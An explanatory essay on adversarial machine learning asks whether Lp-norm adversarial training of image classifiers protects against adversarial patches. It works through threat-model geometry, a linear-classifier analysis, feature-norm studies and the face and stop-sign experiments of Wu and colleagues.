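# Does Lp-norm adversarial training protect against adversarial patches?

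## The two kinds of attack and how adversarial training works

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "banana" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and small deliberate changes to the pixels can make them return the wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an altered picture an adversarial example if it stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one that suits the attacker.

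Some attacks change every pixel slightly. Others change a small area in almost any way and leave the rest of the picture untouched; the changed area is called an adversarial patch. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains a model on attacked pictures, and researchers developed it mainly against slight changes. To determine whether it also protects against patches, we need to state exactly which changes each attacker can make. Researchers call this set of allowed changes the threat model.

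### Faint changes and how to measure them

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the size of a change v as its p-norm:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here vᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value. Take a picture of only four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white): x = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7). An attacker turns it into x' = (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7), so the change is (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Its size depends on the norm:

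- L∞, the largest change to any one pixel, is 0.4.
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L1, the sum of the changes regardless of sign, is 0.7.
- L0, the number of pixels that changed at all, is 2. (This is a plain count; the formula above does not yield it.)

If the attacker had moved all four pixels by 0.4, up or down, L∞ would still be 0.4, but L2 would rise to 0.8, L1 to 1.6 and L0 to 4. A bound on L∞ therefore limits how far each pixel moves but not how many pixels move. Carlini and Wagner name L0, L2 and L∞ as the widely used norms, and *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) lists L1 alongside them. None perfectly measures what a human eye would notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

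An Lp attack is a change whose norm stays below a bound ε, which is usually small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed four groups of adversarially trained models, 186 in total, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. None of the groups involves patches. Three groups faced an L∞ bound, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel pictures in 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Computers store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows each value to move by about 3% of its range. The fourth group faced an L2 bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

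### Patches

A patch attack needs a different description. Let M be a mask, a grid the size of the picture with 1 wherever the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and let δ be the content of the patch. The attacked picture is

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. With M = (1, 1, 0, 0) and patch content (0.8, 0.5), the formula produces the same four-pixel x' as before. Note that δ here is the new content itself, whereas in an Lp attack δ usually stands for the difference added to the picture; the difference that a patch makes is M·(δ − x). Inside the mask δ may take any value a pixel can have. What limits the attacker is the size of the patch and sometimes its position.

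The best-known version of the idea comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Others had already fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, but each pair was made for one wearer. Brown and colleagues wanted a single sticker that would work in any scene. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added their printed sticker to the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

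An ordinary colour printer was enough to make the patch. This is much of the appeal for a physical attacker, who can put a sticker into a scene but has no practical way to change every pixel of someone else's camera image by a prescribed amount. The sticker also does not have to be hard to see. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that a person who did notice the patch might take it for art.

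### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its now usual form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the true label of picture x, and E for the average over pictures. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the true label less probability. S is the set of allowed changes. Training searches for the allowed change that raises the current model's loss most (the inner maximum) and adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change (the outer minimum).

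If the loss is low for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed. But the formula does not include changes outside S, so patches may still fool a model that resists faint changes.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture, the final losses were all close together, which gave them some reason to trust the approximation. From this result they conjectured, without proof, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

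The L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 used a bound of 8 and a step size of 2, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

1. Take a training picture and shift each pixel value at random by at most 8.
2. Run the model, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign of the gradient tells, for each value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
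4. Project: bring any value that has moved more than 8 from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. After seven rounds of gradient, move and projection, update the model's weights so as to lower the loss on the attacked picture.

For example, a value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random shift moves it to 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The next time the same picture comes up in training, the attack starts over against a model that has since changed.

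For a patch, the loop is the same except for the projection, which returns every pixel outside the mask to its original value. Pixels inside the mask can keep any value between 0 and 255, so one that started at 100 can become black or white. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) gets the same result by multiplying the signed gradient by the mask before the step and clipping afterwards.

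An attacker can use the gradient to decide how to change a patch's content, but not where to put the patch. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes an attack on undefended models that tries five random positions per picture and optimizes the content for 500 steps at each. Rao and colleagues instead search for the position during the attack. After each gradient step, they try shifting the patch by a few pixels and keep the shift that raises the loss most. Their patches on CIFAR-10 measure 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the picture, and must stay outside the central 10 by 10 pixels to avoid covering the object.

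Published training recipes also differ in ways unrelated to the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked pictures, whereas Rao and colleagues leave half of each batch clean. A comparison between two published models may therefore reflect differences in recipe as well as in threat model.

### Testing a defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Carlini and Wagner showed this for defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They built new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. A stricter test is a white-box attack, which is computed with full access to the model, including its gradients. According to NIST, testers give the attacker this much access to expose the worst case.

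The alternative is a transferred attack, which the attacker optimizes on other models and then tries on the model under test. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge:

| Attack on the adversarially trained model (L∞, ε = 8/255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained robust copy | 64.2% |
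| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The model would seem almost unaffected if it were tested only with the attack from the normally trained copy. A white-box attack can also be too weak a test if it stops early. Rao and colleagues trained and attacked one model with patches at random positions. Its error was 16.4% after 10 attack iterations and 57.2% after 1,000. The error of a model that had seen only random, unoptimized patches in training rose from 54.7% to 97.5%.

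The table's percentages for models under attack are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly. Each is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it. RobustBench uses a fixed set of four attack methods, called AutoAttack, so that models can be compared. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a normally trained network scores 94.78% on clean pictures and 0.0% under attack, while the top-ranked entry scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The second-ranked entry scored 75.28% under attack until an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

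Lp training usually lowers clean accuracy, so clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with normally trained ones of the same or similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data and the bound. Rao and colleagues found no such loss from patch training on CIFAR-10, where clean error was between 8.7% and 10.1% after patch training and 9.7% after normal training.

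Object detectors need another measure because they draw boxes around the objects in a picture and give each box a label and a confidence. Under AP50, a box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is at least one half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two equal boxes have an overlap of one half when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Average precision then combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of real objects it finds, across all confidence levels. A drop in AP50 under attack can mean missed objects, wrong labels or boxes around nothing, and AP50 alone does not distinguish between them.

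### Which patch, and to what end

An image-specific patch is optimized for one picture, while a universal patch has to work on many. Brown and colleagues therefore averaged over pictures, positions, rotations and sizes while optimizing their universal patch. Because it has to work under all these conditions, a universal patch must be considerably larger than one made for a single picture and a single position. It is the more likely threat on a street, where the attacker cannot know the exact camera view in advance, but it is easier to defend against.

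The attacker's goal matters as much. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack aims at any wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model can resist targeted attacks far better than untargeted ones. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) optimized ten targeted patches on three normally trained networks and tested them on others. One adversarially trained network gave the attacker's chosen label for only 0.3% of the patched pictures, against 9.0% for GoogLeNet, a normally trained network. That low rate overstates the adversarially trained network's robustness, because its accuracy still fell from 64.1% to 48.6%. Part of that loss may come simply from the patch covering some of the picture.

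Brown and colleagues suspected in 2017 that defences built for small changes might fail against large local ones. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether models trained on Lp attacks withstand adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers. They also proposed training on rectangular occlusions, which are patches whose position and content the attacker chooses. This raises the reverse question of whether a model trained against patches withstands faint changes to the whole image. The answers to the two questions may differ, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

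## What the geometry of the two attack sets predicts

A patch attacker and an L∞ attacker can each make changes that the other cannot. In a mid-grey colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, each of the 150,528 values (three per pixel) is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch attacker may replace a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the area. The L∞ attacker may change every value, but only by up to 4/255, or about 0.016.

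### The sizes compared

From grey, a value inside the square can go all the way to black or white, a move of 0.5. The largest possible changes are then:

| Measure | Patch of 50 × 50 pixels | L∞ change of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed (L0) | 7,500 | 150,528 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | 43.3 | 6.1 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 3,750 | 2,361 |

The L2 figures are 0.5 × √7,500 and 4/255 × √150,528. A full-strength patch changes values by about 32 times the L∞ bound, while the L∞ change covers twenty times as many values as the patch. The two sets overlap, since any change of at most 4/255 confined to the square belongs to both.

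The rectangular occlusion attack of Wu and colleagues connects the two sets through two settings, the size of the rectangle and a bound on the change inside it. A small rectangle with a bound of 255 gives a patch attack, while enlarging the rectangle to the size of the picture and lowering the bound to 4 would give the L∞ attack.

An L2 ball of radius 43.3 around the grey picture would contain every such patch, but nobody trains at a radius near that. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compare ImageNet models trained at L2 radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, and they stop at 1 on CIFAR-10 because its pictures are smaller. An L2 radius of 3 allows full-contrast changes to 36 values, or 12 pixels, or a change of about 9/255 to every value in the 50-by-50 square.

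Enlarging the ball until it covers the patch may also make training difficult. A radius of 43.3 would let an attacker change every value in the picture by 28/255. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary L∞ training failed to make progress at 16/255, although they could train at larger bounds by starting with smaller ones and gradually increasing them.

The usual L1 budgets are also far too small for a patch, although an L1 bound looks more promising because it lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few values. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tests models at an L1 radius of 75, one-fiftieth of the L1 distance the patch can reach. *S2O* (2026) uses a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, which is enough to turn 8 grey pixels black or white, while the 8-by-8 patches of Rao and colleagues cover 64 pixels.

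### A linear classifier under both attacks

Norms measure the size of a change, but measuring the harm it does requires a model. The simplest is a linear classifier, invented here for illustration. It multiplies every value of the picture by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and gives the right label if the total is positive. The margin m is the total on the clean grey picture, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights over the whole picture, and ‖w_P‖₁ is the same sum over a window P.

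The L∞ attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the total, which reduces it by ε‖w‖₁. The patch attacker moves the values in P by 0.5 each, which reduces the total by 0.5‖w_P‖₁. An attack succeeds when the reduction exceeds m.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, use the same arithmetic to prove that no patch can change a network's answer. They give each input value an interval, which runs from 0 to 1 inside the patch and is a single point outside it. A linear layer's output can differ from its value at the interval midpoints by at most the sum of each absolute weight times half the width of its interval. On the grey picture, the half-widths are 0.5 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.5‖w_P‖₁. Half-widths of ε everywhere give ε‖w‖₁. The proof has to cover every position the attacker could choose, and a 50-by-50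 patch has 30,625 of them in a picture of this size.

Suppose first that the weights are evenly spread. A patch that covers a share a of the area also covers a share a of the weight, so it does more damage than the L∞ attack when 0.5a > ε, or a > 2ε. For ε = 4/255, the threshold is 3.1% of the picture, a square of about 40 by 40 pixels. With ‖w‖₁ = 100 and m = 2, for example, the L∞ attack lowers the score by 1.57, which is less than m, and fails, while a 50-by-50 patch lowers it by 2.49 and succeeds. At ε = 8/255, the threshold rises to 6.3%. An 8-by-8 patch on CIFAR-10 covers 6.25%, so the two standard attacks on that dataset are almost equally strong in this model.

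If the weights are concentrated, smaller patches are enough, because the damage depends on the share of the weight under the patch. A 10-by-10 patch covers only 0.2% of the picture, but it does more damage than the L∞ attack if more than 3.1% of the weight lies under it.

Resistance to the L∞ attack does not guarantee resistance to patches. If the classifier withstands every L∞ change of size ε, then ε‖w‖₁ is at most m, so ‖w‖₁ is at most m/ε. A window can contain at most all of this weight, so a patch can take away at most 0.5m/ε, which is about 32m for ε = 4/255. The attacker needs to take away only slightly more than m, so this limit does not rule out a successful patch. If the weights are perfectly even, the limit for the 50-by-50 patch is 1.6m, which is still more than the attacker needs.

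Real pictures are not grey, so the exact constants change from picture to picture. For example, a pixel value of 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1. The gap between m and 32m is wide enough that this variation hardly affects the conclusion.

Wu and colleagues considered two reasons why Lp training might do poorly against physical attacks. Lp attacks could be too hard to learn from, or too unlike physical attacks. Their Lp-trained models held up much better against the Lp attacks used in training than against eyeglass frames and stickers, which favours the second reason and fits the linear picture. A similar gap separates L∞ attacks from L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) profiles four models from RobustBench and finds that L∞-trained models are consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

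### Are real networks sensitive in a few places or everywhere?

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its sensitivity can still be spread out or concentrated. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested the ten patches of the ImageNet-Patch collection at three sizes and at every second pixel position on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The resulting maps have stable hot-spots, so a patch's effect depends a good deal on its location. This resembles the linear classifier with concentrated weights.

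A second result appears to point the other way. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. In a linear classifier, such a cap does not weaken the attack if the weights are even, but can weaken it greatly if they are concentrated. For each of 18 combinations of normally trained model, dataset and attack, Shirian et al. looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. That cap was never above 32/255, and the median attack kept 97% of its success. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success of one attack only from 89% to 85%. Results for adversarially trained models varied more.

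The two findings are compatible. Shirian and colleagues used a budget of 20 on ImageNet. An attacker who can change each value by at most 4/255 must change at least 1,275 values to use all of it. That is many values, but it is less than 1% of the picture, and they can lie close together. Success rates are also a coarse measure, since a much weakened attack can still change the label. So the results rule out dependence on a handful of pixels, but they don't rule out dependence on a region.

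### From patches to faint changes

The linear classifier behaves quite differently in the other direction. Suppose that no 50-by-50 patch, wherever it lies, can defeat it. Then 0.5‖w_P‖₁ is at most m for every window, so no window holds more than 2m of weight. Five windows, with a little overlap, span a side of 224 pixels, and therefore 25 cover the picture. Every weight lies in at least one of them, which gives

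‖w‖₁ ≤ 25 × 2m = 50m, and hence ε‖w‖₁ ≤ 0.78m for ε = 4/255.

A linear classifier that resists every such patch also resists the L∞ attack at 4/255, but the converse does not hold. A patch attacker can pick the window with the most weight, so resisting every patch requires low weight in every window, which limits the total weight. Resisting the L∞ attack also limits the total weight, but not how much of it lies in one window.

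The guarantee depends on the L∞ budget, the patch size and where the patch can go. At 8/255 the same sum gives a limit of 1.57m, which is too high to guarantee robustness, and a classifier with even weights that only just withstands the patch loses 1.26m to the L∞ attack. With smaller patches of 44 by 44, the sum needs 36 windows, and the limit at 4/255 rises to 1.13m, which is also too high. The patch must also be able to reach every part of the picture. Training with patches that avoid the centre, as Rao and colleagues did in their experiments, would put no limit on the weights there.

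### How a deep network can break the prediction

Deep networks do not follow this rule. In the first controlled tests, described in the next section, face classifiers trained on patches failed under L∞ attack. This is possible because one step in the derivation needs linearity. In a linear classifier, damage is proportional to the size of the change. If a change of 0.5 throughout a window does at most m of damage, a change of 4/255 does at most about m/32, and 25 such windows together do at most about 25/32 of m, the 0.78m above.

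A nonlinear network's response need not be proportional to the size of a change in its input. The response can level off, so that an extreme change in one place does little more harm than a moderate one. Many faint changes can then do more harm together than a single extreme change.

A small invented network has this combination. It divides the picture into a 4-by-4 grid of cells, each 56 pixels wide, and computes a separate linear score for each cell. The weights in each cell are evenly spread, and their absolute values sum to 100. The network clips each score to between −2 and +2 and adds up the 16 results. Each cell scores +1 on the clean picture, so the margin is 16.

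- A 50-by-50 patch touches at most four cells. It can push each from +1 down to −2, so the total falls by at most 12 and stays positive.
- An L∞ change of 4/255 lowers every cell's score by 1.57, from +1 to −0.57. No score reaches the cut-off, and the total drops to −9.1.

The network withstands the patch but fails under the faint change. Without the cut-off, the network would be linear, and a single patch inside one cell could lower the total by about 40.

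This example proves only that a network can discount extreme local evidence and stay sensitive to faint changes everywhere. The conjecture is that patch training produces such networks. Whether some data force a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation is a separate question, and the theorem on it belongs with the methods for training against several attacks at once.

### What patches do inside a network

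The first half of the conjecture concerns extreme local evidence, which researchers have measured directly in convolutional networks. Such a network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, each computed from one region, called its receptive field. It then averages the vectors and applies a linear layer to get a score for each class. Because these last steps are linear, applying the final layer to each vector separately gives a local prediction.

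*PatchGuard* did this for ResNet-50 with a patch on 3% of the pixels (ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet):

| Share of wrong predictions | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, clean picture | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Local, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Final, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

*PatchGuard* gives two reasons for the damage. First, ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the picture, so a patch anywhere lies inside the field of most features. Second, patches tend to produce extremely large local scores for the wrong class, and these dominate the average. The clean ImageNet figures support the second reason. Most local predictions on clean pictures are wrong, yet ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of these pictures correctly, so the final answer evidently depends on how strong the local scores are as well as on how many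 are right.

A footnote in *PatchGuard* corrects the receptive-field account. A feature depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges, so a patch can lie inside the field and have almost no effect on the feature. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) build on this point in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. In the theory they use, the nominal field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the region that effectively matters to a feature grows only with the square root of that number.

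They argue that a universal patch changes the feature vectors near it and barely affects most of the others. To flip the label, the changes must pull the average towards the wrong class more strongly than the clean vectors pull it towards the right one. Even with the most favourable angles between the vectors, the average length of the changes, times √2, must exceed the average length of the clean vectors. Changes confined to a small part of the grid must therefore be very long to raise the average enough.

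For ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the picture, Yu and colleagues estimate that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. By the same formula, a change of equal length at every position would have to be only 0.71 times that length. This is a reason to expect a whole-picture attack to succeed without any extreme local value.

The estimate is unproven and assumes that the patch's effect on the features hardly depends on the picture behind it, that the weight vectors of the two classes are at right angles, and that training and patch optimization both reach their theoretical limits. Yu and colleagues admit that the last assumption generally does not hold. The measurements are stronger evidence. The estimated minimum held for 99.2% of the test pictures, and the ratio at the patch rose with depth, from 1.05 in an early part of the network to 1.80, 2.98 and finally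 3.39.

Long feature vectors could be just a side effect of the attack. To test this, Yu and colleagues clipped every feature vector longer than a set multiple of the average, between 1.0 and 1.1 for ImageNet, after each module of the network. They readjusted the network's normalization statistics but did not retrain its weights. ResNet-50's accuracy under white-box universal patches rose from 0.3% to between 58% and 60%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by about three to four points. The attacker knew about the clipping and optimized the patches against it, so this is good evidence that much of the attack's effect comes from long vectors. It also establishes that a network can discount extreme local evidence and still classify well.

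*PatchGuard* reaches a similar result by a different method. It uses BagNet, a network with small receptive fields (17 by 17 pixels in the default setting), and deletes the window of local features with the strongest evidence for each class before adding up the rest. The deletion is needed because, even with small fields, one very large local score could dominate an average. On clean ImageNette pictures, BagNet's average accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 95.9% when *PatchGuard* masked windows of up to 8 by 8 features in a grid of 26 by 26. With the full defence, 83.0% of the pictures provably kept their correct label under any patch covering 3% of the pixels.

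Not every patch works through extreme values, however. Brown and colleagues believed their patch succeeded because it was far more salient to the network than real objects, but they did not measure this. *IAP* (2025) tested the idea on patches designed to be invisible, using Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that contribute most to a prediction. For about 70% of the patches, the region of highest attention did not overlap the patch at all. Grad-CAM does not measure the length of feature vectors, so this does not contradict Yu and colleagues, but a defence that looks for one dominant region would miss many such patches. Clipping also helped against patches made for a single picture, where accuracy was 50.6% instead of 58.3%. The derivation does not cover that case, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the result.

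All these networks discount local evidence because their designers built in a mechanism for it. It is less clear whether patch training teaches a network to do the same. Yu and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 against the universal patch of Brown and colleagues. The undefended network scored 28.1%, one with clipping 54.7%, one with the patch training of Wu and colleagues 46.9%, and one with both 68.0%. Adding clipping to patch training therefore raised the score by 21 points, when it should have added little if patch training had already taught the network to ignore long feature vectors. Patch training probably teaches the network to ignore them only in part, and teaches it something else as well, though the training patches also differed from those in the test.

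The second half of the conjecture, continued sensitivity to faint changes across the whole picture, has only indirect support. Yu and colleagues found that clipping works less well as a patch becomes longer. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.4% for a patch four times as wide as it is high, spanning over 44% of the picture's width. They had expected this, because a longer patch has a less concentrated effect. A faint change to the whole picture is the extreme case of a less concentrated effect, so clipping might do nothing against it, but they tested only patches.

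A second, unrelated paper titled *PatchGuard*, from 2025, studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into pieces and weigh them against each other using a mechanism called attention. It sorted brain scans into five groups by how many pieces the last layer's attention took in, and PGD did less damage in the groups with wider attention. The paper likens narrow attention to small receptive fields. If the analogy holds, small receptive fields, which help against patches, may leave a network more exposed to faint changes. But this is a correlation, and it comes from a different task, anomaly detection, and a different type of network. A more direct test would measure feature norms in a patch-trained classifier and attack the same classifier with patches and L∞ changes.

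## The first controlled tests, in both directions

Wu and colleagues had already run part of that test in 2019. They trained some classifiers on faint changes and others on patches, using the same pictures and network designs, and then attacked them with both kinds of change. They did not measure feature norms. They describe their study, presented at the ICLR conference in 2020, as the first to ask whether Lp-based defences protect deep vision models against physical attacks. The answer was not obvious in advance, because an earlier study of malware detectors, with two of the same authors, had found that Lp-based training can protect against attacks that are feasible in practice.

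### Two datasets and three attacks

The face data consist of ten people from the VGGFace collection, with 3,178 pictures for training and 470 for testing, each 224 by 224 pixels. Wu and colleagues gave an existing network, trained to recognize 2,622 people, new final layers for these ten. The second dataset has 16 classes of US traffic signs from the LISA collection, in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. For these, they used a small network with three convolutional layers. Both networks label more than 98% of clean pictures correctly.

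For L∞ training, Wu and colleagues used PGD with 7 or 50 steps and bounds of 4/255 and 8/255. To reach larger bounds, they used a curriculum, starting at 4/255 and repeatedly doubling the bound up to 32/255, with each stage continuing from the previous model.

The L2 counterpart was randomized smoothing. The network is trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At test time, it classifies 1,000 noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent label. A small L2 change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the labels stay the same. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

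They then attacked the models in three ways:

- Eyeglass frames cover 6.5% of a face picture. The attacker optimizes their colours for each picture, in up to 300 steps, to get any wrong identity.
- Stickers are a few small rectangles at fixed places on a stop sign. The attacker optimizes them for up to 1,000 steps, and the test set has 40 stop signs.
- Universal patches are squares covering 5% to 25% of the picture, at random positions and angles. They aim at one chosen wrong label.

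All three attacks were simulated on image files. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) defend this approach in *FACESEC*, a later study of face recognition with two of the same authors. They reason that an attacker who edits a file faces fewer constraints than one who must print a sticker and have a camera see it, so they treat robustness to the simulated attack as a lower bound on robustness to the physical one.

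### Training on rectangles

The patch training that Wu and colleagues propose is ordinary adversarial training with a different attack. Eyeglass frames and stickers look nothing alike, but both cover a small part of the picture. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on a simple covering shape, a rectangle, which they compute in three steps:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the picture, moving 5 pixels at a time on faces and 2 on signs, and record the loss at each position.
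2. Fix the rectangle where the loss was highest.
3. Run PGD inside it with a bound of 255, so that its pixels can take any value.

The rectangular occlusion attack uses a grey rectangle to search for a position, because running PGD at every position would be far too slow. Training on this attack is called defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). Because the search uses a grey rectangle, the position it finds is not always the one where the finished patch is most effective. Rao and colleagues later let the patch move while they optimized it.

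Even the grey search needs a separate run of the network for every position. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only where these sums are largest. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture (100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels) and about 5% of a sign (10 by 5 or 7 by 7).

### Stickers and eyeglass frames

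The sticker attack gave the clearest ranking of the defences:

| Accuracy on 40 stop signs | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| L∞ training (curriculum, 16/255) | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing (σ = 0.25) | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| DOA, faster search | 100% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |
| DOA, full search | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

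With L∞ training, the model classified 17 signs correctly instead of 10, a difference that could be due to chance with so few signs. The gains from smoothing (25 correct) and DOA (about 34 to 36) are too large to be chance.

For each method, the table gives the setting that Wu and colleagues judged best, so every method looks somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. DOA's lead does not depend on this choice. They tried 16 versions of DOA, varying the rectangle, search method and number of PGD steps, and the weakest still classified 71% of the stop signs correctly after 1,000 attack steps.

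In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues called both L∞ training and smoothing "largely ineffective" against physical attacks. That understates the effect of smoothing, which here closed more than half of the gap between the standard model and the best DOA model.

In face recognition, none of the L∞-trained models did particularly well against eyeglass-frame attacks that ran for more than 20 steps. The best of them was trained at 8/255. DOA did much better, and Tong and colleagues reported an 80% improvement against this attack.

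### Where L∞ training did harm

The universal patches produced a stranger result. On faces, L∞ training made the classifier worse against small patches and better against large ones:

| Face accuracy, by share of picture covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| L∞, 4/255, plain (50 steps) | 90.3% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 28.9% | 16.1% |
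| L∞, 4/255, curriculum | 97.9% | 52.5% | 45.4% | 30.9% | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| L∞, 16/255, curriculum | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 97.7% | 81.1% | 58.8% | 33.9% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| DOA, 100 × 50 rectangle | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

Wu and colleagues chose the 16/255 model to represent L∞ training, and its accuracy under a 5% patch is 32 points lower than the standard model's. This choice somewhat exaggerates the harm, since plain training at 4/255 does better at every patch size except the largest. But all eight L∞ models they trained on faces scored below the standard model with a 5% patch, by 23 to 59 points. All eight scored above it with patches of 20% and 25%.

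On traffic signs, the 16/255 model helped at every size:

| Sign accuracy, by share of picture covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| L∞, 4/255, curriculum | 99.0% | 77.2% | 57.3% | 39.0% | 38.9% | 31.1% |
| L∞, 16/255, curriculum | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 95.4% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 33.1% |
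| DOA, 7 × 7 rectangle | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

The gain from adversarial training depends on the training bound. At 4/255, it is close to zero until the patch covers a fifth of the sign. At 32/255, the model classifies only 63.8% of clean signs correctly, so it does worse than the standard model under small patches.

Lost clean accuracy explains only part of the harm on faces. It contributes for plain training at 8/255, which left the face models with only 54% or 67% clean accuracy. But the curriculum model at 4/255 lost just 1.4 points on clean faces and 28 points on faces with a 5% patch. Dividing each model's accuracy under that patch by its clean accuracy removes the effect of pictures it would have got wrong anyway. By this measure, the standard model keeps 81% of its clean accuracy, and the eight L∞ models keep between 41% and 64%.

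The improvement at the other end of the table is partly a floor effect. Under a 25% patch, the standard model scores 5.8%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten people, because a targeted patch pushes nearly every picture towards the same wrong name. Accuracy could fall almost no further, so nearly any change in training could only help, and the improved score of 19% is still too low for a useful face recognizer. But a floor effect cannot explain the harm under small patches or why signs differ from faces. Under a 5% patch, the standard sign model still scored 75.9%, so its accuracy had plenty of room to fall, yet L∞ training raised it.

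A patch hides part of the picture and adds a pattern that pushes the model's prediction towards the attacker's label. Perhaps the L∞-trained face models are less robust than the standard model to missing parts of a face but more robust to the pattern. Small patches would then reduce their accuracy more than the standard model's, and large patches would reduce it less. Testing with plain grey squares of the same sizes could separate the two effects, which accuracy on patched images alone cannot do.

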